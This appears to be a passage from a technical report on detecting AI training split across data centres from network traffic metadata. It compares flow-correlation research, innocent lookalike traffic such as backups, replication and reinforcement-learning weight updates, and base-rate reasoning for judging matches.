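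Older methods for matching streams used standard statistics such as rank correlation, which are unreliable on Tor because its congested relays distort timing. RAPTOR, a leading system at the time, needed five minutes and 100 megabytes of traffic from each connection to match streams among only 50 candidates. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018), in *DeepCorr*, trained a neural network on 25,000 pairs of streams, having recorded both ends themselves. With about 900 packets from each stream, the network chose the right partner 96% of the time, compared with 4% for RAPTOR.

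At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the network found many more of the true pairs when it had longer records: 62% from 100 packets, about 80% from 300 and 95% from 450. Its performance began to decline about three weeks after training, as conditions on Tor changed, and was much worse after three months.

The test compared every incoming stream with every outgoing one. With 25,000 streams at each end, there are about 625 million wrong pairs, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 625,000 false matches alongside 20,000 true ones. Only about 3% of the reported matches would be correct.

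A correct match means that two records show the same stream, but it doesn't indicate what the stream contains. Nasr and colleagues distinguish their method from website fingerprinting, which uses a recording of only the user's end. Their neural network learns how Tor distorts traffic, so it can match streams even when the websites involved weren't in its training data. For cross-site traffic, a similar method could help establish that data leaving site A through an intermediary is the same data that arrives at site B.

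Early tests also assumed that every incoming stream had a partner among the outgoing ones. Wu, Divakaran and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *RECTor* because a real observer sees only part of the network. They compared 500 streams at each end and took the unmatched streams from the same websites and Tor routes as the true pairs, so that wrong pairs would look plausible. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their system found 85% of the true matches when half the streams had partners and 70% when only one in ten did. Both results were better than those of earlier systems, but a method that links one in five unrelated pairs can do little more than narrow down a list of possible matches.

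*InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) tested flow correlation with more realistic numbers of streams. Its method divides each stream into 11 overlapping time windows and uses a neural network to turn each window into a point in an abstract space, where windows from the two ends of one stream should lie close together. It then searches for the nearest points and combines the results from all windows. With about 200,000 streams at each end, this comparison took 39 seconds, compared with 573 seconds for an earlier method.

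The researchers scored the method by the area under the *precision-recall curve*, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. A perfect method scores 1. The new method scored 0.96 when every stream had a partner.

Hong and colleagues then simulated an observer who runs relays with about 1% of Tor's total bandwidth. In ten minutes, this observer would record 13,889 incoming and 36,300 outgoing streams, which form about 504 million possible pairs, only 352 of them true matches. With these proportions, their method's score fell to 0.53, and the earlier method's fell from 0.94 to 0.42. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 500 false matches, more than the number of true ones. They conclude that the scarcity of true matches, not computing power, is now the main obstacle to large-scale flow correlation.

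Some of these difficulties would be smaller between data centres. An observer of 100 sites has only 4,950 pairs to compare, and a training run can last for weeks instead of minutes. Private links also distort timing much less than Tor's relays do. But streams could be harder to tell apart, because traffic from two unrelated training runs with models of the same size and similar schedules could look much more alike than traffic from visits to two different websites.

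Flow correlation also requires the same stream to pass both recording points. Traffic through an ordinary relay between two sites meets this condition because the relay forwards what it receives. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, site A sends data to a central synchroniser, which sends site B a merged update instead of forwarding that data. The Tor experiments did not measure how reliably an observer could link those two transfers.

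## Ordinary activities that produce the same pattern

Companies moved large amounts of data between data centres long before they trained models across them, and most of it was copies. In *BDS+*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues studied a week of traffic among more than 30 data centres of Baidu, the Chinese search company. They estimated that 91% of the traffic came from copying data from one site to several others. The estimate is based on one randomly chosen site, but it was consistent with what they saw elsewhere.

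Google's internal copying service moves an average of 1.2 exabytes (1.2 million terabytes) a day, according to Slashdot's *Need To Move 1.2 Exabytes Across the World Every Day?* (2024). Each site in the example low-communication run would send 29 terabytes a day, about one part in 41,000 of that. The two kinds of traffic may also share cables. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google redesigned its wide-area network as a single system for cloud and AI work. Copying probably makes up a smaller share of traffic on a link built specifically to join AI clusters, but an observer still can't treat large, repeated transfers as unusual.

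### Replication, backups and updates

*Replication* keeps copies of the same data up to date at several sites. *Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) gives Google's reasons for it: copies protect against disk failures and regional disasters, nearby data gives users faster answers, and other sites may have spare capacity. A database that accepts changes at only one site passes them on as they happen, so the traffic is continuous, mostly one-way and lasts as long as the service does. If both sites accept changes, the traffic runs both ways and may be nearly balanced. But its volume follows user activity, so it rarely repeats as exactly as a gradient exchange.

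Some storage systems collect changes and send them at a fixed interval, such as every 15 minutes. This produces regular bursts of traffic, though the bursts are larger when more data has changed.

Scheduled backups usually run one way, at night, and can continue for years. Each may take hours. Zhang and colleagues show a six-hour bulk transfer at Baidu that began at 11 pm. Backup size varies if the software copies only what has changed. Two sites that back up to each other at the same hour produce two-way traffic, but a daily cycle is far longer than INTELLECT-1's 45 minutes or the other training cycles described so far.

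New datasets and software updates typically go from one site to many. In the Baidu data, 90% of copying jobs went to at least 60% of the company's sites, and 70% went to more than 80%. If a job goes to a random 80% of sites, any two given sites will both receive it about 64% of the time. Their incoming traffic then rises together by the same number of bytes, although neither sends the other anything. The jobs are also large enough to resemble training. More than 60% exceeded a terabyte, which takes about 27 minutes to send at 5 gigabits per second. Unlike gradient exchanges, they vary in size and start when there is new data to send.

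File distribution can also produce a symmetric exchange. Zhang and colleagues give the example of site A sending a 3-gigabyte file to both B and C over links that each carry 1 gigabyte per second. Sending the whole file from A to each site takes three seconds, but it takes only two if B and C also exchange pieces they have already received. In those two seconds, B sends C a gigabyte and C sends B a different gigabyte. An observer who saw only the link between B and C would find equal traffic in both directions, as in data-parallel training. The traffic from A would explain the exchange, but the observer would need to see A's links too.

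Content distribution places videos, images and web pages close to their audience, and its traffic flows mostly one way. Its volume peaks when people are watching, often in the evening, or when something popular comes out. Many systems fetch a file only when a local user first asks for it, so the timing depends on the audience rather than a fixed interval.

### Failover tests and scientific simulations

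In a failover test, an operator moves a service from site A to site B to check that the backup works. B may first need a large copy of recent data, and A needs B's changes before it takes the service back. User traffic drops at one site as it rises at the other. A test normally lasts minutes or hours and happens perhaps a few times a year, so it can't explain thousands of evenly spaced bursts. But it can cause a sudden change at both sites that looks like a joint pause.

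A scientific simulation spread over two sites is much harder to tell from training. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each one changes over a short time step. If site A handles one half of the region and site B the other, they must exchange the values along their shared border before either can take the next step. They send each other equal and constant amounts of data for as long as the simulation lasts, and if one site stops, the other has to wait.

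A simulation split between data centres usually sends less data than large-model training, because the sites exchange data only for the cells along their shared border. A cube with 10,000 cells along each edge contains a trillion cells, but a cut through the middle has only 100 million cells along each side. If every cell holds ten numbers of eight bytes, each site sends 8 gigabytes per step. That is far less than the 336 gigabytes in the DiLoCo example, but it is also the size of the gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model at two bytes per value. Such simulations are uncommon between distant sites because their steps are often so short that waiting for remote data would waste most of the computing time, but metadata alone can't exclude one.

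Most scientific traffic between sites consists of data files rather than simulations in progress. *Networking at the WLCG* (2024), a presentation about the computing grid that handles data from CERN's particle collider, lists work on marking packets so that engineers can learn how experiments use the network, even though the users are cooperative.

### AI work other than joint pretraining

A developer that has finished a model sends copies to the sites that will run it. Fressancourt and colleagues note that these sites may be close to the users. Successive versions with the same design are the same size, so distributing them resembles the repeated, equal-sized transfers of training. However, the copies travel one way, often to many sites, and weeks may pass between versions.

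Inference can also send heavy traffic between sites. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate attention results for each token, called the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every word of its answer. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, proposes using one site to read long prompts and send the cache to another site, which writes the answers. The researchers calculate from measured processing speeds for a trillion-parameter model that 32 chips reading prompts would send an average of 13 gigabits per second. That is almost five times the 2.7 gigabits per second of the example training run.

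For a data centre with 10,000 chips and another model of similar size, the projected traffic is 1.8 terabits per second, which is more than the example run would send in each direction if it exchanged gradients at every step. Proposed bandwidth caps assume that running a model needs far less traffic than training one, and such systems will undermine that assumption if they become common.

The cache traffic has a different pattern, though. It runs mainly from the site that processes prompts to the site that generates responses, although stored caches can occasionally move the other way. A 32,000-token prompt produces about 0.7 gigabytes of cache, and a 128,000-token prompt about 2.4 gigabytes. In the proposed system, the link would carry caches for about 1.6 prompts of varying length every second, so the traffic would follow users' requests rather than a fixed cycle, and it could continue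 for as long as the service ran.

In *WANSpec* (2026), a small model drafts the next few words and a larger one checks them, with part of this work done on spare chips in other regions. The regions exchange frequent messages, but these are probably much too small to be the gradients of a large model.

Training at one site can create traffic with another site if the training data is stored there. Large operators normally avoid this. *Photon* (2024) explains that they keep the data in the same region as the chips because bandwidth is usually about ten times lower between regions than within one. But *Hiding Latencies in Network-Based Image Loading for Deep Learning* (2025) tested an eight-chip machine in Oregon that read images from Northern California, and *Optimizing Cloud-to-GPU Throughput for Deep Learning With Earth Observation Data* (2025) tested a similar arrangement with satellite images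 between two regions of Microsoft's cloud. A customer that stores data with a company like Backblaze and rents chips elsewhere may have little choice but to train this way.

Training data travels from storage to the chips. If the software fetches a new batch for every step, this traffic can repeat in time with the training steps. That pattern is evidence of training at one site, but not of joint training across sites. Text needs little bandwidth. A batch of 63 million tokens at four bytes each is about 250 megabytes, which requires 0.2 gigabits per second if a step takes ten seconds. Images and video need much more.

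The traffic may also stop soon after the run begins. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training system with 504 chips in which each machine loaded about 200 gigabytes from shared storage during the first 25 minutes. The storage traffic then fell almost to zero because the machines used their local copies. That system was at a single site, but traffic from a remote store would follow the same pattern if the software worked the same way.

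### One site trains while others generate samples

In some reinforcement learning, one site updates the model while others generate answers. This is distributed training in a broad sense, because all the sites contribute to one model. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the mostly one-way traffic of this setup with the balanced exchange between sites that average gradients.

The timing can closely resemble that of low-communication training. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance uses in production. It reports that trainers typically send new parameters every few minutes to every few tens of minutes, a range that includes the example run's 1,000-second cadence. The paper also reports a test across two data centres with a 9-billion-parameter model, whose parameters took up about 20 gigabytes. With the older software, each of four groups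 of chips fetched its own copy, so about 80 gigabytes crossed between the sites per update. The new system sends one copy across and shares it locally. An observer inferring the model's size from the older traffic could therefore overestimate it by a factor of four.

Developers can shrink the transfers much further by sending only the parameters that changed. In most of the models Ruan and colleagues measured, 1% to 3% of the parameters changed at each step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, their system reduced each transfer from 16 gigabytes to about 0.2 gigabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports reductions of up to about 100-fold.

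Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites an average update of 20.3 gibibytes (about 22 gigabytes) for a trillion-parameter model, just under 2% of the model's full size. This is close to the size of the fragments in the Streaming DiLoCo example, which were 17 gigabytes, so the direction of the traffic is much better evidence than its volume.

The sizes of successive transfers may also help distinguish transfers of model weights from gradient exchange. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, gives an example in which the full model is sent every 25 steps, with updates of 3% to 5% of its size in between. One large transfer followed by 24 small ones would be unusual for gradient exchange.

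The sites don't need a direct connection. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its Composer 2 model with chips in three regions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer uploaded a few gigabytes of model updates to shared cloud storage at every step, and sites in the United States and Europe downloaded them independently. From outside, this traffic looks somewhat like that of Decoupled DiLoCo's central synchroniser, except that the updates flow only from the trainer to the sites that generate samples.

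This one-way pattern doesn't exclude gradient exchange elsewhere in the same run. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes runs with several trainers, which send parameters to the machines that generate samples and exchange gradients among themselves. A 32-billion-parameter model has 128 gigabytes of gradients at four bytes per value. If the trainers are at different sites, the links between them can carry symmetric traffic while all the other links carry one-way updates.

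### Common causes

Two sites can also show the same traffic rhythm without exchanging data if a third factor affects both. *Large-Scale Measurements and Prediction of DC-WAN Traffic*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, found that matching traffic was common at Baidu. The study used 18 days of flow records to compare urgent traffic, such as responses to users, on 330 busy routes between data centres. Urgent traffic made up about 38% of the total. In more than half of the comparisons, the correlation was at least 0.6, positive or negative, and about 60% of the routes matched at least 50 others this closely. An observer who treated a correlation of 0.6 as evidence of joint work would therefore suspect most of Baidu's network.

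The researchers used raw traffic volumes, so the daily cycle probably accounts for many of these matches. But they also found that traffic from similar services tends to rise and fall together. Among the closest 1% of matches, 56% were between routes that carried a similar mix of services, against 19% of all comparisons. In one close match, the two routes shared no data centre and both carried mainly AI services, a category that Baidu defines as distributed machine learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that events such as a sudden rise in user requests affect similar services at the same time. An observer who saw traffic at two AI sites rise and fall together might easily conclude that they were training one model.

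*Shared clocks* are a simple cause. Most computers set their clocks to the same international standard, and administrators tend to schedule jobs at round times, so two unrelated companies may both start a job every hour on the hour. Unlike training runs, these jobs return to their timetable after a delay and, if they follow local time, shift by an hour when daylight saving begins.

A central scheduler can coordinate sites more closely. *Photon* describes one that replans where data is placed across regions every day, which can take up to five hours. Baidu's BDS+ system reassigns routes within seconds and speeds up bulk copying when online traffic falls. Transfers on two links under its control could speed up together even if they carry unrelated files.

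Subtracting the weekly average removes most of the daily cycle in *user demand*, but not the effect of a holiday, a football final or a major news story. AI agents may make demand even less predictable. The opinion article *It's not your model* (Wasilewski, 2026) argues that agents produce more sudden and simultaneous traffic than people do, but it gives no measurements of how this affects traffic between sites.

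*Network faults* can look like joint pauses. If a cable serving both sites fails, unrelated transfers stop together, then all start catching up when it is restored. An observer can check whether everything on the route stopped or only the suspicious traffic. Congestion has subtler effects. Baidu's 11 pm transfer pushed a link past its 80% safety limit and increased delays for urgent traffic on it more than thirtyfold. When two routes compete for the same capacity, traffic on one can also slow down as traffic on the other speeds up.

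### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares each explanation with gradient exchange. It assumes the observer can separate the traffic between the two sites from all other traffic. If an encrypted tunnel merges several jobs, two unrelated one-way transfers in opposite directions can look like one two-way exchange, and several of the "usually" entries become "no".

| Explanation | Usual direction and rhythm | Feature that would tell it apart | Can metadata alone exclude it? |
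|---|---|---|---|
| Database replication | One-way or two-way; continuous | Volume follows user activity | Usually |
| Scheduled backup | One-way; often nightly | Direction and fixed clock times | Usually |
| Full snapshots sent both ways | Two-way; fixed interval | A delay at one site leaves the other's timing unchanged | No, if the sites coordinate their snapshots |
| Dataset or software update | One-way to many sites; irregular | Many sites receive the same amount | Usually |
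| File distribution in which receivers swap pieces | Two-way between receivers; irregular | Matching traffic from a third site | Only if the third site is visible |
| Content distribution | One-way; follows the audience | Direction and varying volume | Usually |
| Failover test | One way, then back; rare | Ends within hours, and user traffic changes site | Yes |
| Simulation split between sites | Two-way; every time step | Often a smaller volume | No |
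| New weights for serving sites | One-way; days or weeks apart | Direction and long gaps | Yes |
| Cached attention data | Mostly one-way; follows requests | Varying sizes and gaps | Usually |
| Training data from a remote store | One-way; steady, or heavy only at the start | Direction | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with one training site | Large updates out, small samples back | Direction | Yes on that link, but trainers elsewhere may exchange gradients |
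| Shared clock or scheduler | No transfer needed; any rhythm | Timing returns to the timetable after a delay | No, if a scheduler adjusts both sites to delays |
| Shared user demand | No transfer needed; daily, with sudden peaks | Many other sites change at the same time | Usually |
| Shared network fault | No transfer needed; rare | Unrelated traffic on the route also stops | Usually |

### Two sites that exchange snapshots

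If two sites each sent the other a 336-gigabyte snapshot every 1,000 seconds for weeks, their traffic would have the same two-way symmetry, constant volume, steady rhythm and persistence as the example DiLoCo run.

An innocent explanation could be that the sites are training two separate models and storing each other's backups. Training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of everything needed to resume after a failure. For each parameter, this might include two bytes for the working value and 12 bytes for a more precise copy and the optimiser's records. A model with 24 billion parameters would then have a 336-gigabyte checkpoint. If each site trains such a model in ten-second steps and sends a checkpoint to the other site every 100 steps, the traffic between them matches the example run.

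Published descriptions of checkpointing support parts of this explanation. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) notes that in data-parallel training a checkpoint's size doesn't depend on the number of chips, so clusters of different sizes could produce identical transfers. The interval is also plausible, since *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a system that typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes saving 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps during pretraining and 14.5 terabytes every two steps during a later stage of reinforcement learning. However, these papers don't describe sending every checkpoint to another site, and many operators would probably keep most of them nearby and send only a few elsewhere.

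Data-centre backups could produce the same traffic without any training. Each site might send the other a full image of a fixed-size storage volume at scheduled 1,000-second intervals. This is possible but would be wasteful, because most storage systems send only the changes.

The statistical tests don't settle the matter, because two equally regular cycles match whatever their cause.

A disturbance would be more informative. An example is the earlier case in which site A stops for 300 seconds halfway between two exchanges, assuming its network connection stays up.

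| Activity | A's later bursts | B's later bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint DiLoCo run | 300 seconds late | 300 seconds late |
| Snapshots sent by the clock | On the old timetable | On the old timetable |
| Two separate runs that save every 100 steps | 300 seconds late | On the old timetable |
| Coordinated snapshots, timed from the previous one | 300 seconds late | 300 seconds late |

If site B keeps its old timetable, the sites are almost certainly not training together using the original DiLoCo. If both sites shift, the observer can rule out both separate training runs and snapshots triggered by a clock. Coordinated snapshots remain possible, because a database that spans both sites may wait until both are ready so that its two copies agree.

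Even if neither site stops, an observer can learn something from the timing of the bursts. Those from a joint run would drift from any fixed timetable, while scheduled snapshots would stay within seconds of theirs. The bursts of two separate training runs would probably stop coinciding well before the end of a 27-day record.

If an operator enlarges a storage volume from 336 to 350 gigabytes, traffic needs to change in only one direction. In data-parallel training, a change in precision or model size normally affects traffic in both directions at once, because both sites send updates for the same parameters.

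With a precise tap, the observer could also compare the timing of the two directions within each burst. In the ring method of all-reduce, B can't return a finished piece until it has received A's contribution, so congestion that slows traffic from A to B should also slow traffic from B to A. Two ordinary snapshots can finish independently. But independent transfers wouldn't rule out joint training, because with only two sites, training software can also have each site send its whole update and average the updates locally. This method sends the same volume of data, and neither direction has to wait for the other.

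Five-minute counters are too coarse for this last test, though they could show a lasting 300-second shift. An observer with only those counters might have to wait for a failure at one site. If both sites then shifted together, the observer still couldn't tell a joint run from a coordinated snapshot.

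## How far a match should shift belief

Suppose the traffic of two sites passes a test for a shared rhythm, and the test has a false-alarm rate of 1%. This means that 1% of the pairs that are not training a model together pass the test. The share of passing pairs that are training together also depends on how common joint training is among all the pairs, so the false-alarm rate alone does not show that the two sites are 99% likely to be training together.

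Lawyers call this confusion the *prosecutor's fallacy*. *The rarity of DNA profiles* (Weir, 2007) describes it for DNA evidence. People learn that the odds are billions to one against a stranger's DNA matching the sample, and wrongly conclude that the odds are billions to one that the suspect left it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. It is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

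posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior and posterior odds express the observer's belief before and after the test. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the sites are training together than if they aren't. If a test detects 90% of joint runs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.

Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives the example of a random drug test in a population where 3% of people use heroin. The test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. A positive result makes someone more than seven times as likely to be a user, but the probability is still only about 23%.

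### Searching 200 sites

In an invented example, an observer is searching for joint training in a country with 200 data centres and has traffic records from all of them. The data centres form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. In five of these pairs, the two centres are training a model together, and the test detects 90% of joint runs.

| | Pairs | Flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate | Flagged at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
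| Training together | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Not training together | 19,895 | 199 | 20 |
| Total | 19,900 | 203 | 24 |
| Share of flagged pairs that are real | | 2% | 18% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds are 5 to 19,895, or about 1 to 3,979. Multiplying by 90 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 44, which is a probability of 2%.

Most of the country's data centres would also be involved in at least one false alarm. Each site belongs to 199 pairs, so if the errors are independent, it has only a 14% chance (0.99 to the power of 199) of avoiding false alarms entirely.

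A higher detection rate hardly helps. If the test found all five joint runs, the share of flagged pairs that are real would rise only from 2.2% to 2.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reaches the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins. In its example, a system produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expects that staff would soon stop responding to them.

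The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 4,400 for half the flagged pairs in the 200-site example to be real. The shift test described earlier can't guarantee a rate that low with a 27-day record of five-minute readings. Such a record has 7,776 readings, so the observer can slide it by fewer than 3,888 readings in each direction. The lowest rate the test can guarantee is therefore about 1 in 3,900, and the slides needed to reach it would leave almost no data to compare.

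False-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% are realistic for a related problem, detecting training at one facility from its power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that catches at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulated power data at a 1% false-alarm rate. For a full day of observation, it reports a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

Repeated searches produce more false alarms. Testing every pair on new data each week at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than 10,000 false alarms a year. One site visit per false alarm would amount to about a third of the roughly 30,000 annual inspections that Parshall cites for the US workplace-safety regulator.

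Searches of DNA databases have also found matches that seemed very unlikely. Two people among the 65,493 in an Arizona database matched at nine places in the genome, although the estimated probability of that profile was 1 in 754 million. The database contains more than two billion pairs of people, and Weir calculates that the chance of finding at least one such match was about 94%.

Watching more of a network doesn't necessarily raise the base rate of true matches. In the Tor simulation by Hong and colleagues, doubling the observer's relay bandwidth increased both the number of true matches and the number of possible pairs almost fourfold, so the base rate hardly changed.

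An observer who finds a match by searching should adjust for the search only once. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) considers a search that finds a single match in a DNA database. For the claim that the source of the sample is somewhere in the database, it divides the usual likelihood ratio by the number of profiles. The 200-site example concerns one particular pair, and its low prior odds already account for the search, so the likelihood ratio stays at 90.

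### What longer observation can't remove

Chance matches become rarer as the record gets longer, because unrelated runs drift apart. But some innocent pairs of sites share a rhythm for a real reason, such as exchanging coordinated snapshots, and will still match after a year.

Suppose that 100 of the innocent pairs in the example run a lookalike job that always passes the test. With a 1% rate of chance matches among the rest, the observer's list has about 302 pairs, of which 1.5% are real. If the observer watches long enough to eliminate every chance match, the list shrinks to the 100 lookalikes and 4.5 real pairs, so only about 4% are real. Further observation doesn't raise that share, because the lookalikes always pass. Even if the longer record let the test detect all five joint runs, the share would be just under 5%.

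The likelihood ratio shows why. If d is the detection rate, q the share of innocent pairs that run a lookalike job, and c the rate of chance matches among the others, then

likelihood ratio = d / (q + (1 − q) × c)

Longer observation reduces c but not q. In the example, q is 0.5%, so with 90% detection the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 180. To raise the ratio above that, the observer needs a kind of evidence that differs between training and the lookalike, such as how both sites respond when one stops.

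In *Too good to be true*, Gunn et al. (2016) found a similar limit in a model of police identity parades. They assumed a 50% chance that the suspect was guilty and a 1% chance that the parade was biased. In a biased parade, 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. However many witnesses agreed, the probability of guilt never reached 95%. After the first few identifications, each additional one lowered that probability, because complete agreement was more likely in a biased parade than in a fair one.

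Traffic can also match the pattern expected of training too closely. The timing within a real training run varies, so an observer who scored matches only by their regularity would rank scheduled jobs above many training runs.

### Features that arise together

An observer can apply Bayes' rule to each feature of the traffic in turn, multiplying in a new likelihood ratio each time. But each ratio has to be conditional on the features already counted.

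Suppose the observer looks for two-way symmetry, constant volume, a steady rhythm and persistence over weeks, and each feature appears in 90% of joint runs and 10% of innocent pairs. Each feature then has a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own. Multiplying the four ratios gives 6,561, which would raise the probability for a pair in the 200-site example to 62%.

That calculation assumes that only 1 innocent pair in 10,000 has all four features, or about two pairs in the whole country. But 100 pairs run a snapshot job, which produces all four features by itself. The true likelihood ratio is therefore about 180 at most, and the probability is about 4%.

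To avoid this error, the observer should ask how common the second feature is among innocent pairs that have the first, then how common the third is among those with the first two, and so on. If most innocent pairs with a steady rhythm and constant volume also have symmetric traffic, finding symmetry adds very little evidence of training.

Cross-correlation and coherence use the same two records, so a pair that passes one test is likely to pass the other, and passing both adds less evidence than it seems to. A second carrier's record of the same transfer helps confirm that the first record is accurate, but it is no evidence of what the transfer was for.

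Small dependencies between the features being compared can together make a coincidental match much more likely. The DNA profiles in common use when Weir wrote covered 13 places in the genome, and analysts multiplied the match probabilities for each place. When Weir allowed for shared ancestry, at a level considered very conservative for forensic work, the probability of a full match between two people rose tenfold, from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Data centres have something like shared ancestry, since many use the same software, suppliers and default settings.

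### Explanations missing from the list

The likelihood ratio also depends on which innocent explanations the observer has considered. Suppose a month of bursts matches so well that coincidence would produce such a match one time in a million. If coincidence is the only alternative, the likelihood ratio is 900,000, and the pair is 99.6% likely to be training together. But if 20 of the 19,895 innocent pairs run a job, unknown to the observer, that always produces such a match, the probability falls to 18%.

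Axelsson warned that a detection rule may respond to harmless activity that nobody knew about when the designer wrote the rule. This is a concern for AI data centres because their work changes quickly. For instance, the proposals to send cached attention data between sites are recent, so an older list of heavy traffic sources would probably have omitted these transfers.

One safeguard is to reserve some probability for innocent explanations the observer hasn't listed. If the observer assumes that 1 in 1,000 innocent pairs will match for such a reason, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, however well the records agree. This figure is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that the list is complete.

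### What the observer already knows

The 200-site search assumes the same prior odds for every pair, but an observer usually knows something about the sites. Suppose 20 of them have large clusters of AI chips, and all five joint runs are between these sites. The 20 sites form only 190 pairs, so the prior odds that a given pair is training jointly are 5 to 185, or 1 to 37. With the same test and the same 1% false-alarm rate, a match then gives a 71% probability of joint training, compared with 2% in the 200-site search.

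The improvement is smaller if lookalike jobs are concentrated at the same sites, which seems likely because sites with AI chips have the most reason to send one another checkpoints and new model versions. If 10 of the 185 innocent pairs run a job that always passes, the probability falls from 71% to 28%.

A common owner or a private fibre link also raises the prior odds of joint training, while a lack of suitable chips at one site practically rules it out. If the observer chose two sites because of heavy traffic between them, that traffic is already part of the prior odds and can't count again as new evidence.

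The Tor Project's *Traffic correlation using netflows* describes timing evidence as very effective for confirming an existing suspicion but questions whether it can identify whom to investigate in a large search. For example, a method with a 6% false-alarm rate would wrongly match one stream to 6,000 of 100,000 candidates. The same distinction applies to data centres. If separate evidence, such as a leaked document, had already given a pair a 20% probability of joint training, a match with a likelihood ratio of 90 would raise it to 96%.

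### When the records don't match

The same test misses 10% of joint runs and correctly leaves 99% of innocent pairs unflagged. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, and reduces the odds of joint training about tenfold. The table shows how each result changes the probability of joint training, ignoring lookalike jobs.

| What the observer knew | Before the test | After a match | After no match |
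|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that sets the pair apart | 0.025% | 2% | 0.0025% |
| Both sites have large AI clusters | 2.6% | 71% | 0.3% |
| Separate evidence points to this pair | 20% | 96% | 2.5% |

In a broad search, a negative result is reassuring mostly because the base rate is low. Axelsson similarly points out that when intrusions are very rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, no matter how poor the detector is. In the 200-site example, a broken test that never flagged anything would still be correct for about 99.97% of pairs.

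A negative result is much weaker evidence if the sites use a type of training that the test wasn't designed to detect. Suppose the test finds 90% of ordinary DiLoCo runs but only 20% of runs in which each site works at its own speed and communicates through a central synchroniser. For the second type, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.8. It would lower a 20% prior probability of training only to 17%.

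The record may also be too short. INTELLECT-1's machines worked without exchanging data for 38 minutes in each cycle of about 45, so a 15-minute record that started at a random time would have had a 51% chance of containing no part of an exchange. Kryś and colleagues cite the long interval between exchanges as one reason a run's communication pattern may be hard to recognise.

If the record leaves out a possible route, the sites may have exchanged updates over that route. If an encrypted link always runs at the same rate, its record looks the same with or without training, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result shouldn't change the observer's belief.

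A very low total volume can be much stronger evidence than a missing rhythm. Suppose reliable counters on every route show that two sites exchanged only a few megabytes in a month. If half of innocent pairs exchange that little, but only 1 joint training run in 1,000 could work with so little traffic, the likelihood ratio is 0.002. A 20% probability of joint training would then fall to 0.05%. The exceptions would include runs in which developers train parts of a model almost independently.

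### A search by cooperating cloud providers

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting a split training run is probably feasible, but their observer is a group of cloud providers with far more information than traffic records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies know who their customers are. Each company records the hardware, duration, computation and network use of every workload, and shares the important figures with the others or with a regulator. They also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a slower run would fall behind the state of the art. They admit that information sharing is only partly in place, and expect the main obstacles to be political and legal.

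Seferis and Fist's method first sorts workloads into three groups. If a customer declares that a workload is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider compares the workload's total computation, computing speed and bandwidth between machines with a threshold for each. It classifies the workload as training if it reaches all three thresholds, potential training if it reaches only one or two, and something else if it reaches none. The computation threshold has to be low because several small workloads may add up to a large run. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations where the legal limit is 10²⁶.

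The method then examines each customer's possible training workloads over every time interval. It adds up the computation of workloads that ran one after another, since a customer could pass a half-trained model from one to the next. It also adds up workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D. It then combines the two checks and lists the customer for inspection if the total computation or speed reaches the limit.

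The choice of D matters a great deal. Seferis and Fist would estimate it by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of gradient updates, then lowering it by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For the example model with 671 billion parameters, 1.34 terabytes times 235,000 steps is about 315,000 terabytes. The low-communication version of that run sends about 790 terabytes from each site. The method catches this run if the full figure is divided by 1,000, which puts D at about 315 terabytes, but misses it if the figure is divided by only 100, which puts D at about 3,150 terabytes. Over 27 days, 315 terabytes is an average of just 1.1 gigabits per second, which ordinary copying between large sites can easily exceed.

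The algorithm measures how much data the workloads exchange but doesn't check the timing. Seferis and Fist argue that regular exchanges would be recognisable even with 1,000 times less traffic. This is plausible if the provider already knows that both workloads look like training. On its own, the pattern is weaker evidence, because the lookalike jobs can also produce large, regular transfers.

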